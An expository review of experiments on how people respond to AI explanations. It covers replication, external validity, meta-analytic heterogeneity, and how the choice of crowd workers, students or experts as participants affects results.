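# Replication and External Validity in Experiments on How People Respond to AI Explanations

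## What explanation experiments measure and what it means for a result to carry over

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that give people a reason for an AI system's output, such as which inputs influenced it most. These methods matter mainly when an AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides, such as when a doctor reads a scan, a judge sets bail, or a bank clerk weighs a loan. Developers hope explanations will help people follow good recommendations and catch bad ones. Researchers have run many experiments to test this, but the results often disagree. Most results also come from easily recruited participants doing short, artificial tasks, so anyone who wants to use a result has to ask whether it would hold elsewhere.

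### Explanations and the standard experiment

Suppose the bank clerk is reviewing a loan application and an AI system recommends refusal. A feature attribution explanation shows which inputs mattered, for example that the applicant's low income and two missed payments counted against the loan and ten years in the same job counted for it. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases, such as three earlier applicants with about the same income and debts, none of whom repaid. A counterfactual explanation shows what change to the inputs would have changed the recommendation. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, describe an applicant who would have received the loan if their income had been $10,000 higher. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, treats these types as the most common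 in decision support.

To test whether AI recommendations and explanations help, a researcher takes a set of cases with known outcomes and randomly assigns people to one of three conditions. Unaided participants see only the case, participants in the AI-only condition also see the AI's recommendation, and participants in the explanation condition see the case, the recommendation and the reason for it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their decisions reflects what they saw, apart from chance variation.

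Comparison with the AI-only condition, in which people see the recommendation without an explanation, tests the effect of the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it. A comparison with unaided people also includes the effect of the recommendation, which can be most of the total. Pooling many studies, Haag finds that explanations add only a small gain over AI advice alone.

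Accuracy is one of several outcomes these experiments measure. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted the measures in 97 papers with user studies into trust, understanding, usability, and how well the person and AI perform together. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They can measure understanding by forward simulation, in which a participant predicts the AI's output on a new case. Reliance is the share of cases on which the participant follows the AI, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong.

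Simple arithmetic connects reliance with accuracy when a task has only two possible answers. Let *a* be the share of cases on which the AI is right, *c* the share of its right recommendations that a person follows, and *w* the share of its wrong recommendations that the person follows. Rejecting a wrong recommendation then means getting the case right, so

accuracy = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*).

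If an AI is right on 70% of cases and a person follows 80% of its right recommendations (*c*) and 60% of its wrong ones (*w*), that person scores 68%. Suppose an explanation makes the AI more convincing whether it is right or wrong, raising *c* by 3 points and *w* by 7. Overall reliance then rises by about 4 points, and accuracy stays at 68%. A researcher who recorded only reliance would correctly report an effect of explanations, and one who recorded only accuracy would correctly report none.

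### How often researchers test explanations on people

Few papers on explainable AI test their methods on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the literature database Scopus with a professional librarian and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that pointed to human involvement, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". After reading these, the team set 16 aside as off topic, such as literature reviews and philosophical arguments, and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested the method on people.

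The "fewer than 1%" in the title is 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. Of the 237 on-topic papers whose abstracts suggest a human test, 128 (54%) contain one, so nearly half contain none. One passage of the paper gives 56%, which does not match these counts.

The 0.7% is probably too low. The search for human involvement looked for "human" or "user" next to a word like "experiment", "trial" or "interview", but not "study", although "user study" is the field's usual name for such an experiment. It therefore missed papers whose abstracts mention a user study but none of the listed phrases. The 18,254 papers also include some that have little need for such a test, such as those that use explanations for scientific discovery. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only bring the figure to 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences,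 one in five of which included an evaluation with users. That figure is the better guide for work at those conferences. Nobody has a good figure for the whole literature, but it seems safe to say that only a small minority of papers evaluate with users.

Some of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report the number of participants, and in many the evaluation consisted essentially of asking them whether the method seemed explainable.

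### A model case

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran the full three-condition design on each of two datasets. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and put 50 in each of the six groups. Half of the participants saw Census records and judged whether the person described had a high or low income. The other half saw COMPAS records, which describe criminal defendants in the United States, and judged whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

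Each participant did 10 practice trials and 50 test trials. On every trial they read a short description, chose one of two answers, rated their confidence and then learned whether they had been right. The median participant took 18 minutes and earned $4. The AI was right on about 84% of the Census cases that participants saw and 69% of the COMPAS cases. Its explanations were "anchors", if-then rules naming a few features that are enough to produce the prediction whatever the other features are. Haag groups anchors with counterfactuals as their logical opposite, since an anchor shows which changes would leave the output the same.

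On the Census cases, people with AI advice did better than unaided people, whether the advice came with an explanation (p < 0.001) or without one (p < 0.01). The AI-only and explanation groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 28% of the time). On the COMPAS cases, the three groups did not differ reliably. Unaided participants already scored 63.7% there, so always following the AI would have gained them only five or six percentage points. Explanations did not raise confidence or change how often people followed the AI. Of the 200 participants who had AI advice, 14 were more accurate than the AI advising them, 10 in the AI-only groups and 4 in the explanation groups.

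Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the AI-only condition, the Census result would have looked like a success for explainable AI.

In their abstract, they report "no conclusive evidence" that explanations have a meaningful impact, which is suitably cautious. In the discussion, they go too far by ruling out a lack of statistical power as the reason they found no effect. They chose the sample size to detect a medium effect, and the key comparison on each dataset is between two groups of 50 people. If scores in those groups vary about as much as they did among the unaided COMPAS participants (a standard deviation of 9 points), an experiment of this size would miss a true gain of 3 points more than half the time.

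The team also collected its data early, in January 2020, nearly three years before chatbots that can explain their answers in prose came into wide use. The study used one kind of explanation and two small classifiers.

### Repeating the experiment

A reader who doubts the finding could first check its reproducibility, which means getting the same numbers by rerunning the original analysis on the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* distinguishes this from robustness, which is whether the finding survives other defensible analyses of the same data. Reproducibility is a basic requirement, but many papers do not meet it. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* sampled 600 papers and found that only 144 had made their data available. Of the 143 papers it could assess, it rated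 53.6% as precisely reproducible. Even perfect reproducibility would reveal little about explanations, because rerunning the analysis of the 300 Mechanical Turk workers cannot show how another 300 would behave.

That requires a direct replication, which repeats a study with new data and procedures as close as possible to the original. Here, it would mean recruiting new workers but using the same Census and COMPAS cases, anchors and feedback. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports repeats of 274 claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated by the usual test, a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. The project selected only positive findings, so its success rate is relevant to the claim that AI advice helped with the Census cases, but hardly relevant to the failure to find a benefit from explanations.

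A conceptual replication tests the same hypothesis with a different task, material or measure. Three members of the original team have since published what amounts to one. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, kept the Census data, replaced COMPAS with records of secondary-school students who passed or failed a course, and recruited 320 people through Prolific, another online platform. The language model GPT-4o supplied the predictions and, in three of the four conditions, a written explanation in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. None of the explanations reliably changed accuracy compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.44 across all four conditions), but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation. In an exploratory analysis, much of that increase came from cases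 where the AI was wrong, the pattern in which extra reliance does not improve accuracy.

The agreement between the two experiments is some evidence that the result carries over, because their explanations look very different. The evidence would be stronger if the teams did not overlap and the experiments did not share a dataset. If the results had disagreed, we could not have told whether the first was a fluke or whether prose explanations work where rules do not. A conceptual replication changes several things at once, so a failure seldom shows which change mattered.

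FORRT's *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, a guide to repeating studies, warns that there is no consensus on the terms across fields. The line between direct and conceptual replication is also blurry, because no repeat is exact. *Investigating the replicability* gives the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its stimulus. A repeat today could show Obama, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which features of the stimulus the original claim depends on, which is a matter of theory.

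### Where a sound result can stop holding

External validity is whether a causal effect found in one study holds elsewhere. The methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell asked whether it holds for other persons, treatments, settings and outcomes, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies their scheme to experiments with AI systems. Even if the model case has no flaws as an experiment, its result can fail to carry over when any one of these four changes.

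Generalising across persons involves three groups. The sample is the 300 people whose answers Alufaisan and colleagues analysed. The study population is everyone who could have been in the sample, roughly the Mechanical Turk workers who might have accepted a $4 task in January 2020. The target population is the people the claim is about. The paper's title refers to "human decision-making", which could mean judges, loan officers or anybody at all. The p-values apply only to generalising from the sample to the study population, and only if the workers who signed up resemble those who did not. No statistic in the paper covers generalising to judges. That requires either data from judges or an argument that the differences between judges and crowd workers do not matter here. Lai and colleagues call it unclear whether results from crowd workers would generalise to judges or doctors. They might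 not, because an experienced loan officer who reads an anchor rule may notice that the model has ignored something important, which a layperson has no way of knowing. The same officer may also be too sure of their own judgement to read the rule at all.

The model case tested one kind of explanation, the anchor, with two classifiers. An anchor names features that participants could already see on the screen, so it may have had little to add. Other explanations add more. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalysed two earlier experiments, and in one of them explanations reliably improved people's decisions about which texts were deceptive. In the other, where people judged whether a text was positive or negative, they gained little, and the explanations had contained hardly any useful information beyond the prediction itself. A finding that explanations did not help is therefore about the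 particular explanations tested. It may also depend on the AI's accuracy, since a person working with a system that is nearly always right has few errors to catch.

Settings include the task and the circumstances in which people do it. Participants in the model case made 50 quick decisions with nothing at stake for the person described, and each of the two possible answers was correct half the time, which is rare in a court or a bank. They also learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a judge waits two years to find out whether a defendant reoffends, and may never find out. The feedback could have taught participants when to distrust the AI, so that the explanation added nothing. If so, the same explanation might help a judge who gets no feedback, though this is speculation. One result clearly failed to carry over between tasks within the experiment, because AI advice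 raised accuracy on the Census cases but did not reliably do so on the COMPAS cases. A study that used only one of the datasets would have missed this difference. The datasets differ in subject, number of features and how often the AI was right, so the experiment cannot show which of these was responsible.

Experiments also differ in the outcomes they measure. A null result on accuracy doesn't show whether explanations change trust, help people predict the model's output, or expose a model that relies on race. Even two measures of what seems to be the same outcome can give different results. When Alufaisan and colleagues asked participants who had AI advice how they had made their decisions, 80 described using the data and did not mention the AI, 39 described combining the two, and only 16 said they had mainly used, trusted or followed the AI. Yet the advice had raised accuracy on the Census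 cases. If the team had measured reliance by these answers alone, they might have concluded that most participants ignored the AI.

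## How much results differ between studies

Results differed slightly even within the model case. On the Census records, people who saw an anchor explanation averaged 73% correct, compared with 70% for people in the AI-only condition. On the COMPAS records, the explanation group did worse, averaging 60% compared with 64%. Results also vary across a wider collection of experiments, in which some explanations seem to help, others seem to hurt, and many make no clear difference. It makes sense to estimate how much of this variation is due to chance before looking for other reasons.

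### Separating chance from real differences

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Because studies score people on different scales, the analyst converts each result to a standardised mean difference (*g*), the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) did this conversion for the model case in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. On the Census records they put the standard deviation at 10.6 points, so a gain of 3 points gives *g* = 0.28. On COMPAS they put it at 7.0, so a loss of 3.9 points gives *g* = −0.55.

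Each *g* has sampling error, because a different 50 workers would have scored a little differently. With two groups of *n* people, the standard error (the typical size of that error) is about √(2/*n*), or 0.2 for groups of 50. Even if an explanation had no effect, an experiment of this size could easily produce a *g* anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The two results from the model case differ by 0.83, nearly three times the standard error of such a difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

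A random-effects model applies the same reasoning to many studies at once. It treats each result as a sum of three parts:

observed *g* = *μ* + *u* + *e*.

Here *μ* is the average true effect across all settings, *u* is the difference between that average and the true effect in this study's setting, and *e* is sampling error. The number of participants determines roughly how large *e* should be. In the model, the remaining scatter comes from *u*. The standard deviation of *u*, called tau (*τ*), measures heterogeneity in the same units as *g*. If *τ* is 0.2, true effects typically lie about 0.2 above or below the average.

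To check whether any scatter remains, analysts compute a statistic called *Q*. They divide each result's distance from the pooled average by that result's standard error, then square these ratios and add them up. If the studies differed only by chance, *Q* would be close to the number of results minus one. I-squared is the share of *Q* above that value. For example, the main comparison in Haag's meta-analysis has 68 results and a *Q* of 133.5, where chance alone would give about 67. I-squared is therefore (133.5 − 67)/133.5, or 50%.

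I-squared is a proportion, although people often read it as the amount of heterogeneity. It rises with the size of the studies because larger studies have less sampling error. If each of those 68 comparisons had included ten times as many participants and the true effects had varied just as much, I-squared would have been about 91%.

Someone planning an experiment, or deciding whether to add explanations to a product, wants to know what the true effect might be in one new setting. A confidence interval does not answer this, since it describes only the uncertainty about the average. The answer is a prediction interval:

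*μ* ± *t* × √(*τ*² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the pooled average and *t* is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. Schemmer and colleagues pooled 11 comparisons between explanation and AI-only groups, with 999 observations. Their average was 0.07, with a confidence interval of −0.15 to 0.30 and a *τ* of 0.27. The standard error was about 0.115 and the multiplier for so few results is 2.26, so the formula gives 0.07 ± 0.67. Up to rounding, this is their published prediction interval, −0.59 to 0.74, which runs from a substantial loss to a substantial gain. More studies would shrink the standard error towards zero, but they would not shrink *τ*.

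### The average effect of an explanation

Haag drew on more studies, 33 from 27 papers. All of them measured accuracy on decisions that were right or wrong and compared separate groups of people. Participants who received AI advice with an explanation did better than unaided participants, with a pooled *g* of 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants). Their advantage over participants who received AI advice alone was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these effects are roughly 5 points for the advice and explanation together and 1 point for adding the explanation to the advice.

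The small average has been stable as the evidence has grown. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier version with 16 studies, also found an average of 0.09, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.18. The three syntheses share experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They also define "explanation" differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag allowed it in the AI-only condition.

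Haag's interval is probably too narrow. The 68 results come from at most 33 studies, because one control group often serves several explanation groups. Haag divided the size of each control group among its comparisons so that no participant was counted twice. But comparisons within a study also share a task and an AI system, and Haag's statistical model treats them as independent. The lower end of the interval is only 0.01, so a modest correction could push it below zero.

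Poor methods may also have raised the average. Haag graded each study with RoB 2, a standard checklist for randomised trials that covers how researchers assigned participants, whether they dropped people afterwards, and whether they reported results selectively. Seventeen studies were at low risk of bias, twelve raised some concerns and four were at high risk. A common fault was not explaining how participants had been assigned to groups. Against the AI-only condition, the average gain was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones, and these averages differed by more than chance would readily produce (p = 0.02). The 0.11 figure is doubtful because the paper reports p = 0.02 for it alongside an interval of −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero and so is inconsistent with that p-value.

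Leaving out the high-risk studies removes nine of the 68 results and lowers the average from 0.09 to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15, p = 0.06). The effect is then no longer statistically significant, though the change in the average is negligible in practice. The steady rise from low to high risk may be partly due to chance. In the 2024 version by Haag, the averages from low to high risk were 0.07, −0.02 and 0.38, so the high-risk studies still had the largest average but the other two groups were in the opposite order. A few weak experiments do seem to report unusually large benefits, but these results don't support a firm conclusion about how the other two groups differ.

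"Low risk" is also a lenient grade here. RoB 2 normally treats the lack of an analysis plan written in advance as a concern, but Haag waived this when it was the only fault, because preregistration is uncommon in many research areas. The low-risk group can therefore include studies whose researchers could choose among several analyses after seeing the data. If those choices tended to favour explanations, even 0.05 would be too high. One symptom of publication bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones, and a test found no sign of this in the comparison with AI-only groups (p = 0.52). This is mildly reassuring, but the test cannot detect flexible analysis that affects large and small studies alike.

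The type of explanation people saw made no reliable difference (p = 0.49). The average gain was 0.11 for feature attribution explanations, 0.07 for example-based ones and −0.02 for counterfactual ones. This ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a design, because it was nearly the reverse in Haag's smaller sample two years earlier, where the gains were 0.18 for example-based explanations, 0.17 for counterfactual ones and 0.06 for feature attribution. The null result also does not show that the types work equally well, because the 2026 interval for counterfactuals, among which Haag counts anchors, runs from −0.26 to 0.21.

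### How far the true effect may range

Haag describes the effect of explanations as highly contingent but gives no range. The published figures allow a rough estimate, which is an illustration and not a result of the paper. The comparison with AI-only groups has about 113 participants per result (7,706 divided by 68), or 57 in each group. The typical standard error is therefore √(2/57), or 0.19. An I-squared of 50% means that true differences and sampling error contribute equally to the scatter, so *τ* is also about 0.19. The prediction interval then runs from about −0.3 to 0.5. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an explanation in a new setting could change it by anywhere from −3 to +5 points. If true effects follow a bell curve, explanations would lower accuracy in about a third of settings.

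Disagreement between individual experiments is weak evidence that the true effect varies. By the same arithmetic, if the true effect were 0.09 in every experiment, the explanation group would still, by chance, score lower than the AI-only group in about a third of experiments of this size. Most of these experiments are also far too small to detect an effect of 0.09.

The estimate of *τ* depends heavily on a few results. Haag removed five that were unusually far from the average. The average barely changed, at 0.10, but I-squared fell from 50% to 15%, and the remaining scatter was no longer distinguishable from chance (p = 0.15). On the same rough assumptions as before, *τ* drops to about 0.08 and the prediction interval narrows to between −0.1 and 0.3. Explanations would then do harm in about one setting in ten.

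Haag infers that most of the variation comes from a small number of study conditions and likely reflects differences in context. This is reasonable but stronger than the calculation supports. Among 68 results, about three would fall outside the usual limits by chance even if the model were exactly right, and deleting the most extreme results always lowers I-squared. The 15% therefore underestimates the heterogeneity, and the 50% may overestimate it if some of the five results are mistakes. In the comparison with unaided people, by contrast, I-squared was still 84% after three extreme results were deleted, so the variation in how much people gain from AI advice and explanation together does not depend on a few odd experiments.

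Both figures also come from a selective sample. To make the studies comparable, Haag excluded experiments in which each participant worked under several conditions, experiments that showed explanations only after the task, and experiments in which people predicted the model's output. Haag also used only some of the data from certain included papers. For example, one paper tested both faithful and random explanations, but Haag analyzed only the faithful ones, and only with an AI of medium or high accuracy. The true effects probably vary more than these figures suggest across the full range of what researchers call explanation experiments.

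### Syntheses of human-AI work in general

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a much larger synthesis, but it addresses a different question, whether people and AI perform better together than alone. It collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The combination outperformed people alone by an average effect size of 0.64, but did worse than the better of the two alone by an average of 0.23. I-squared was above 90% for both comparisons.

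In October 2026 the same team published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for papers, screen them, extract the numbers and rerun the analysis on a schedule as new papers appear. The October run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI, and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. The averages are similar: people working with AI do better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The team checked 30 papers at each stage by hand, and an agent built on a different company's model audited another 30. The agent's decisions on which papers to include after full reading matched the original ones 83% of the time, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data.

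| Synthesis | Comparison | Results pooled | Average *g* (95% interval) | I-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explanation against AI-only | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
| Haag, 2026 | Explanation against AI-only | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | Explanation against unaided | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 85% |
| Haag, 2026 | Explanation against unaided | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
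| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Any AI help against unaided | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Any AI help against unaided | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 93% |

Vaccaro and colleagues also report a *τ*² of 0.40 for gains over unaided people in the 2024 data. This makes *τ* about 0.63 and implies a prediction interval of roughly −0.6 to 1.9. Gains from AI help therefore vary about three times as much as gains from explanations, based on the rough estimate above.

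The two analyses seem to conflict on explanations. In the 2024 data, people gained 0.62 over working alone when the AI gave an explanation and 0.65 when it did not, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give the topic less attention. In the 2026 data, the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). A developer could easily take the much larger 2026 analysis as proof that explanations work.

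The analysis compares different experiments, so a difference between those with and without explanations may not be caused by the explanations. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without the AI, but they did not randomly assign experiments to include an explanation. Experiments with explanations may therefore also differ from the others in task, participants or AI system. For example, in the 2024 figures, people gained 0.74 from AI help when the AI was better than they were, and 0.40 when they were better than the AI. If the AI were better than people in 80% of experiments with explanations and 50% of those without, the average gains would be 0.67 and 0.57. This difference of 0.10 would appear even if explanations had no effect.

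Vaccaro and colleagues themselves describe these comparisons as exploratory, note that the characteristics of experiments overlap, and did not correct for the number of characteristics they tested. Smaller experiments in the new data also tend to report larger gains over unaided people, which can be a sign of publication bias. The analysis requires only an unaided group and a group with AI help, so its experiments need not include a group given AI help without an explanation, which would isolate the explanation's effect. Haag's estimate of 0.09 comes from much less evidence, but it is based on comparisons between groups within the same experiment and is the better guide to what an explanation adds.

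### Real dependence on context, or weak methods

There are two main ways to interpret the variation in the effects of explanations. The first is that explanations help in some settings and harm in others, and research needs to identify which. The second is that the true effect is small nearly everywhere, and errors and poor methods produce most of the variation. Researchers cannot tell from the statistics which is right, because *τ* measures all variation except sampling error, including variation caused by mistakes.

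Some of the variation in *g* may come from how many cases researchers use to measure each person's accuracy. Suppose people's true accuracy averages 70% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and an explanation adds 3 points. If each person judges 50 cases, luck on individual cases raises the standard deviation of their scores to about 9 points, and *g* is 0.34. If each person judges only 10 cases, the standard deviation is about 16 points and *g* falls to 0.19, even though the explanation improves accuracy by the same amount. Vaccaro and colleagues raise the related problem that some experiments in their data measured accuracy on as many as 500 images and others on as few as 15, which their model does not account for.

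Errors in reconstructing published numbers may also explain some of the differences. In the comparison by Schemmer and colleagues between explanation and AI-only groups, the lowest result is −0.55, from the COMPAS half of the model case. The highest is 1.36, from an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on choosing insulin doses, which compared 15 people given example-based explanations with a control group counted as 8. Both results are clearly different from zero in the meta-analysis, but neither original team reported a significant difference. Schemmer and colleagues calculated standard deviations from the standard errors and confidence intervals in the papers, and a standard deviation that is too small puts *g* too far from zero. It is unclear whether this happened here, but Haag took summary statistics from their work for some studies that lacked an exact standard deviation, so any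 such mistake could have carried over into the larger analysis.

The weaknesses in method that RoB 2 detects do not explain why results vary between studies. After Haag removed the studies at high risk of bias, I-squared was 53%, slightly higher than before. Those studies raise the average but add little to the variation.

There is strong evidence that the effect of AI advice in general depends on context. Advice helped people much more when the AI was better at the task than they were (0.74) than when they were better (0.40), which makes sense because a weak adviser has less to offer. Other patterns are harder to interpret. Schemmer and colleagues found that, compared with working unaided, getting advice with explanations helped people a good deal on tasks with text (0.72) and not at all on tasks with tables of data (0.01). But all eight results on tables came from two papers, and seven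 of those results concerned criminal defendants. The difficulty of predicting what defendants will do could explain the pattern just as well as the format of the data could.

For explanations, the main theory is cognitive fit, which holds that people do better when the way information is presented suits the mental work the task requires. A counterfactual asks the reader to think through a hypothetical change, which could help someone exploring how a system behaves but slow down someone sorting comments quickly. Haag uses the theory to make sense of the mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which separates the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation within a single decision process, also concludes that different tasks may need different support. The idea is plausible, but Haag's meta-analysis did not test it, because no one rated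 how well each explanation suited its task before looking at the results. Without such ratings, any success can be called a fit and any failure a misfit, so no result could count against the theory.

Three experiments in which people judged whether mushrooms were edible give better evidence that results depend on context. An overlapping group of researchers ran them with different samples, including visitors to a public art festival. According to Haag, people who received explanations outperformed people who received only AI advice in all three. Consistent gains on one task would be expected if results depend on context, but they could also come from the way one research group builds its materials. Only a different group repeating the task could distinguish these possibilities.

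Both readings are probably partly right, and the second deserves more weight than it usually gets. It is well established that AI advice helps much more in some settings than in others. The evidence that the same is true of explanations is weaker, because the spread in results shrinks greatly when five are removed. Neither study quality nor explanation type accounts for the spread, and other possible causes remain untested. Haag could not examine the AI's accuracy, the validity of the explanations or participants' familiarity with AI, because most papers did not report these or varied too little in them. Results may also depend on whether participants learn after each case if they were right. Until more papers report such details, someone planning an experiment in a new setting should allow for anything from a modest loss to a moderate gain.

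## Choosing participants: students, crowd workers and the intended users

Many experiments on AI explanations don't recruit the people the AI system is meant for. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments in which people used AI to analyse data and make decisions. They list 24 tasks, excluding those with conversational systems, and in 15 the participants were not the system's intended users. They see this as one reason why results in the field contradict each other.

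The usual substitutes for the intended users are students and crowd workers (people who do paid studies on platforms such as Mechanical Turk). Both are convenience samples, chosen because they are easy to recruit.

### Why researchers seldom recruit the intended users

Crowd workers are cheap and quick to recruit. Alufaisan and colleagues paid theirs about $13 an hour, and a platform can supply hundreds within days. Students are nearly as convenient, since a lecturer can invite a whole class.

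Professionals cost more, but finding enough of them is harder than paying them. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, gave doctors and medical students a voucher worth about $38 for an hour's work, only three times the Mechanical Turk rate. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, emailed hospitals across the United States and Canada to recruit 128 radiologists and 128 other physicians, but got 106 and 117, for a task that took 10 to 15 minutes. Ethics approval can add delay, especially if a hospital must also agree, but it need not be a serious barrier. MIT's ethics board exempted the X-ray experiment from full review.

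A shortage of experts also limits the design. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested doctors with expertise in dermatology on diagnosing skin disease, and 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, on the card game blackjack. It divided the lay people into eight groups but the doctors into only two, both of which received explanations. Because the doctors had no AI-only condition, the experiment could not show what explanations added to their decisions.

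### How the choice of participants can change the result

Domain knowledge has the most direct effect. In the arithmetic example from the first section, an explanation made a person follow more of the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and accuracy stayed the same. Suppose another person knows the subject well enough to notice when an explanation makes no sense. With the same AI, which is right on 70% of cases, explanations lead this person to follow 3 percentage points more of the right recommendations and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises by 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 7 = 4.2 points. An experiment would therefore correctly find a clear benefit if its participants were like the second person, and correctly find none if they were like the first.

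Knowledge can also make an explanation less useful. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, domain experts rely less on explanations of single recommendations, because they can often decide from the raw data. They care more about how the model works overall. It is therefore hard to predict from theory alone whether experts will gain more or less from explanations than lay people.

Familiarity with AI is a separate kind of knowledge. Computing students may understand a technical display that a nurse would not, or may trust it more because it looks like something from their course.

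Participants also differ in motivation. A crowd worker on a fixed fee earns more per hour by finishing sooner, so accepting every recommendation without reading it is a sensible strategy. Doctors bring their knowledge to an online experiment, but they have fewer of the strong reasons to be careful that they have at work. Gaube and colleagues point out that their physicians knew no real patient would be affected.

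Student samples are younger than most working populations and more educated than many of the people who will use a product. Expert samples can also be young. Half of the physicians in Gaube's experiment were between 25 and 34.

Finally, crowd workers may have taken part in many similar studies. They may recognise the trust questionnaire, or expect the AI to make mistakes because it did in an earlier study. Small pools of experts can have the same problem. Gaube and colleagues reused X-ray cases from an experiment two years earlier and asked people who had taken part in it not to join the new one. The data were anonymous, so they could not check whether anyone had.

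### People with and without a background in AI

*The Who in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether familiarity with AI changes how people see explanations. It compared 96 students taking an AI course at an American university with 53 Mechanical Turk workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. On a five-point knowledge test, the students averaged 4.7 and the workers 0.9. Everyone earned $10 for about half an hour.

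Participants imagined being stranded on another planet while robots crossed a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. They watched videos of three robots that took the same actions and differed only in how they commented on them. One gave reasons in ordinary language. Another only stated its action, such as "I will move right". The third displayed bare numbers, the system's estimates of how useful each action would be. Nobody told participants what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to. Participants then ranked the robots on confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance.

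The robot that gave reasons came first overall, and the two groups did not differ reliably in how they ranked it (p = 0.32). But students had about twice the odds of crowd workers of giving the robot with numbers a higher rank, and the reverse was true of the robot that stated its actions. Students also judged the robot with numbers more intelligent than the one that stated its actions (p = 0.011), while crowd workers had no clear preference among the three on intelligence. If Ehsan and colleagues had tested only students, they might have concluded that showing numbers makes an AI system seem smarter to people in general. The numbers had no labels, so even the students had little basis for judging that robot more intelligent.

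The experiment does not show that AI knowledge caused the difference, because one group consisted of students and the other of crowd workers, and the groups probably also differed in age and in why they took part. Ehsan and colleagues mention students without an AI background as a natural comparison for later work, and including them would remove much of this problem. The experiment also measured how participants ranked robots, so it does not show whether either group would make better decisions with one kind of explanation.

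### Lay people and experts

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) gave novices and people with training in entomology the same 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods. A simulated classifier labelled each picture, and a heat map, a form of feature attribution, marked the parts that supposedly led to the label. The classifier labelled 19 of the 40 correctly. Half of each group saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. After every five pictures, participants rated their trust in the classifier.

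Novices significantly overestimated the system's accuracy and trusted it about equally whether they saw its correct labels or its errors first. The order strongly affected trust among people with training. Of the 28 who saw correct labels first, 21 said their trust began high and then fell, as it should have. Of the 27 who saw errors first, only 8 said their trust rose as the system improved, and 11 said they never trusted it. A researcher who tested only novices would have missed this effect of early errors.

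The heat maps probably did little to help novices find mistakes. An entomologist on the team drew them by marking the areas she would use to identify the animal, so even a wrong label came with a sensible-looking map. Only someone who could already identify the animal would notice the error. Every condition included explanations, so the experiment could compare trust between the groups but could not measure how explanations affected either one. Most novices were studying computing, so the groups may also have differed in familiarity with AI as well as in knowledge of insects.

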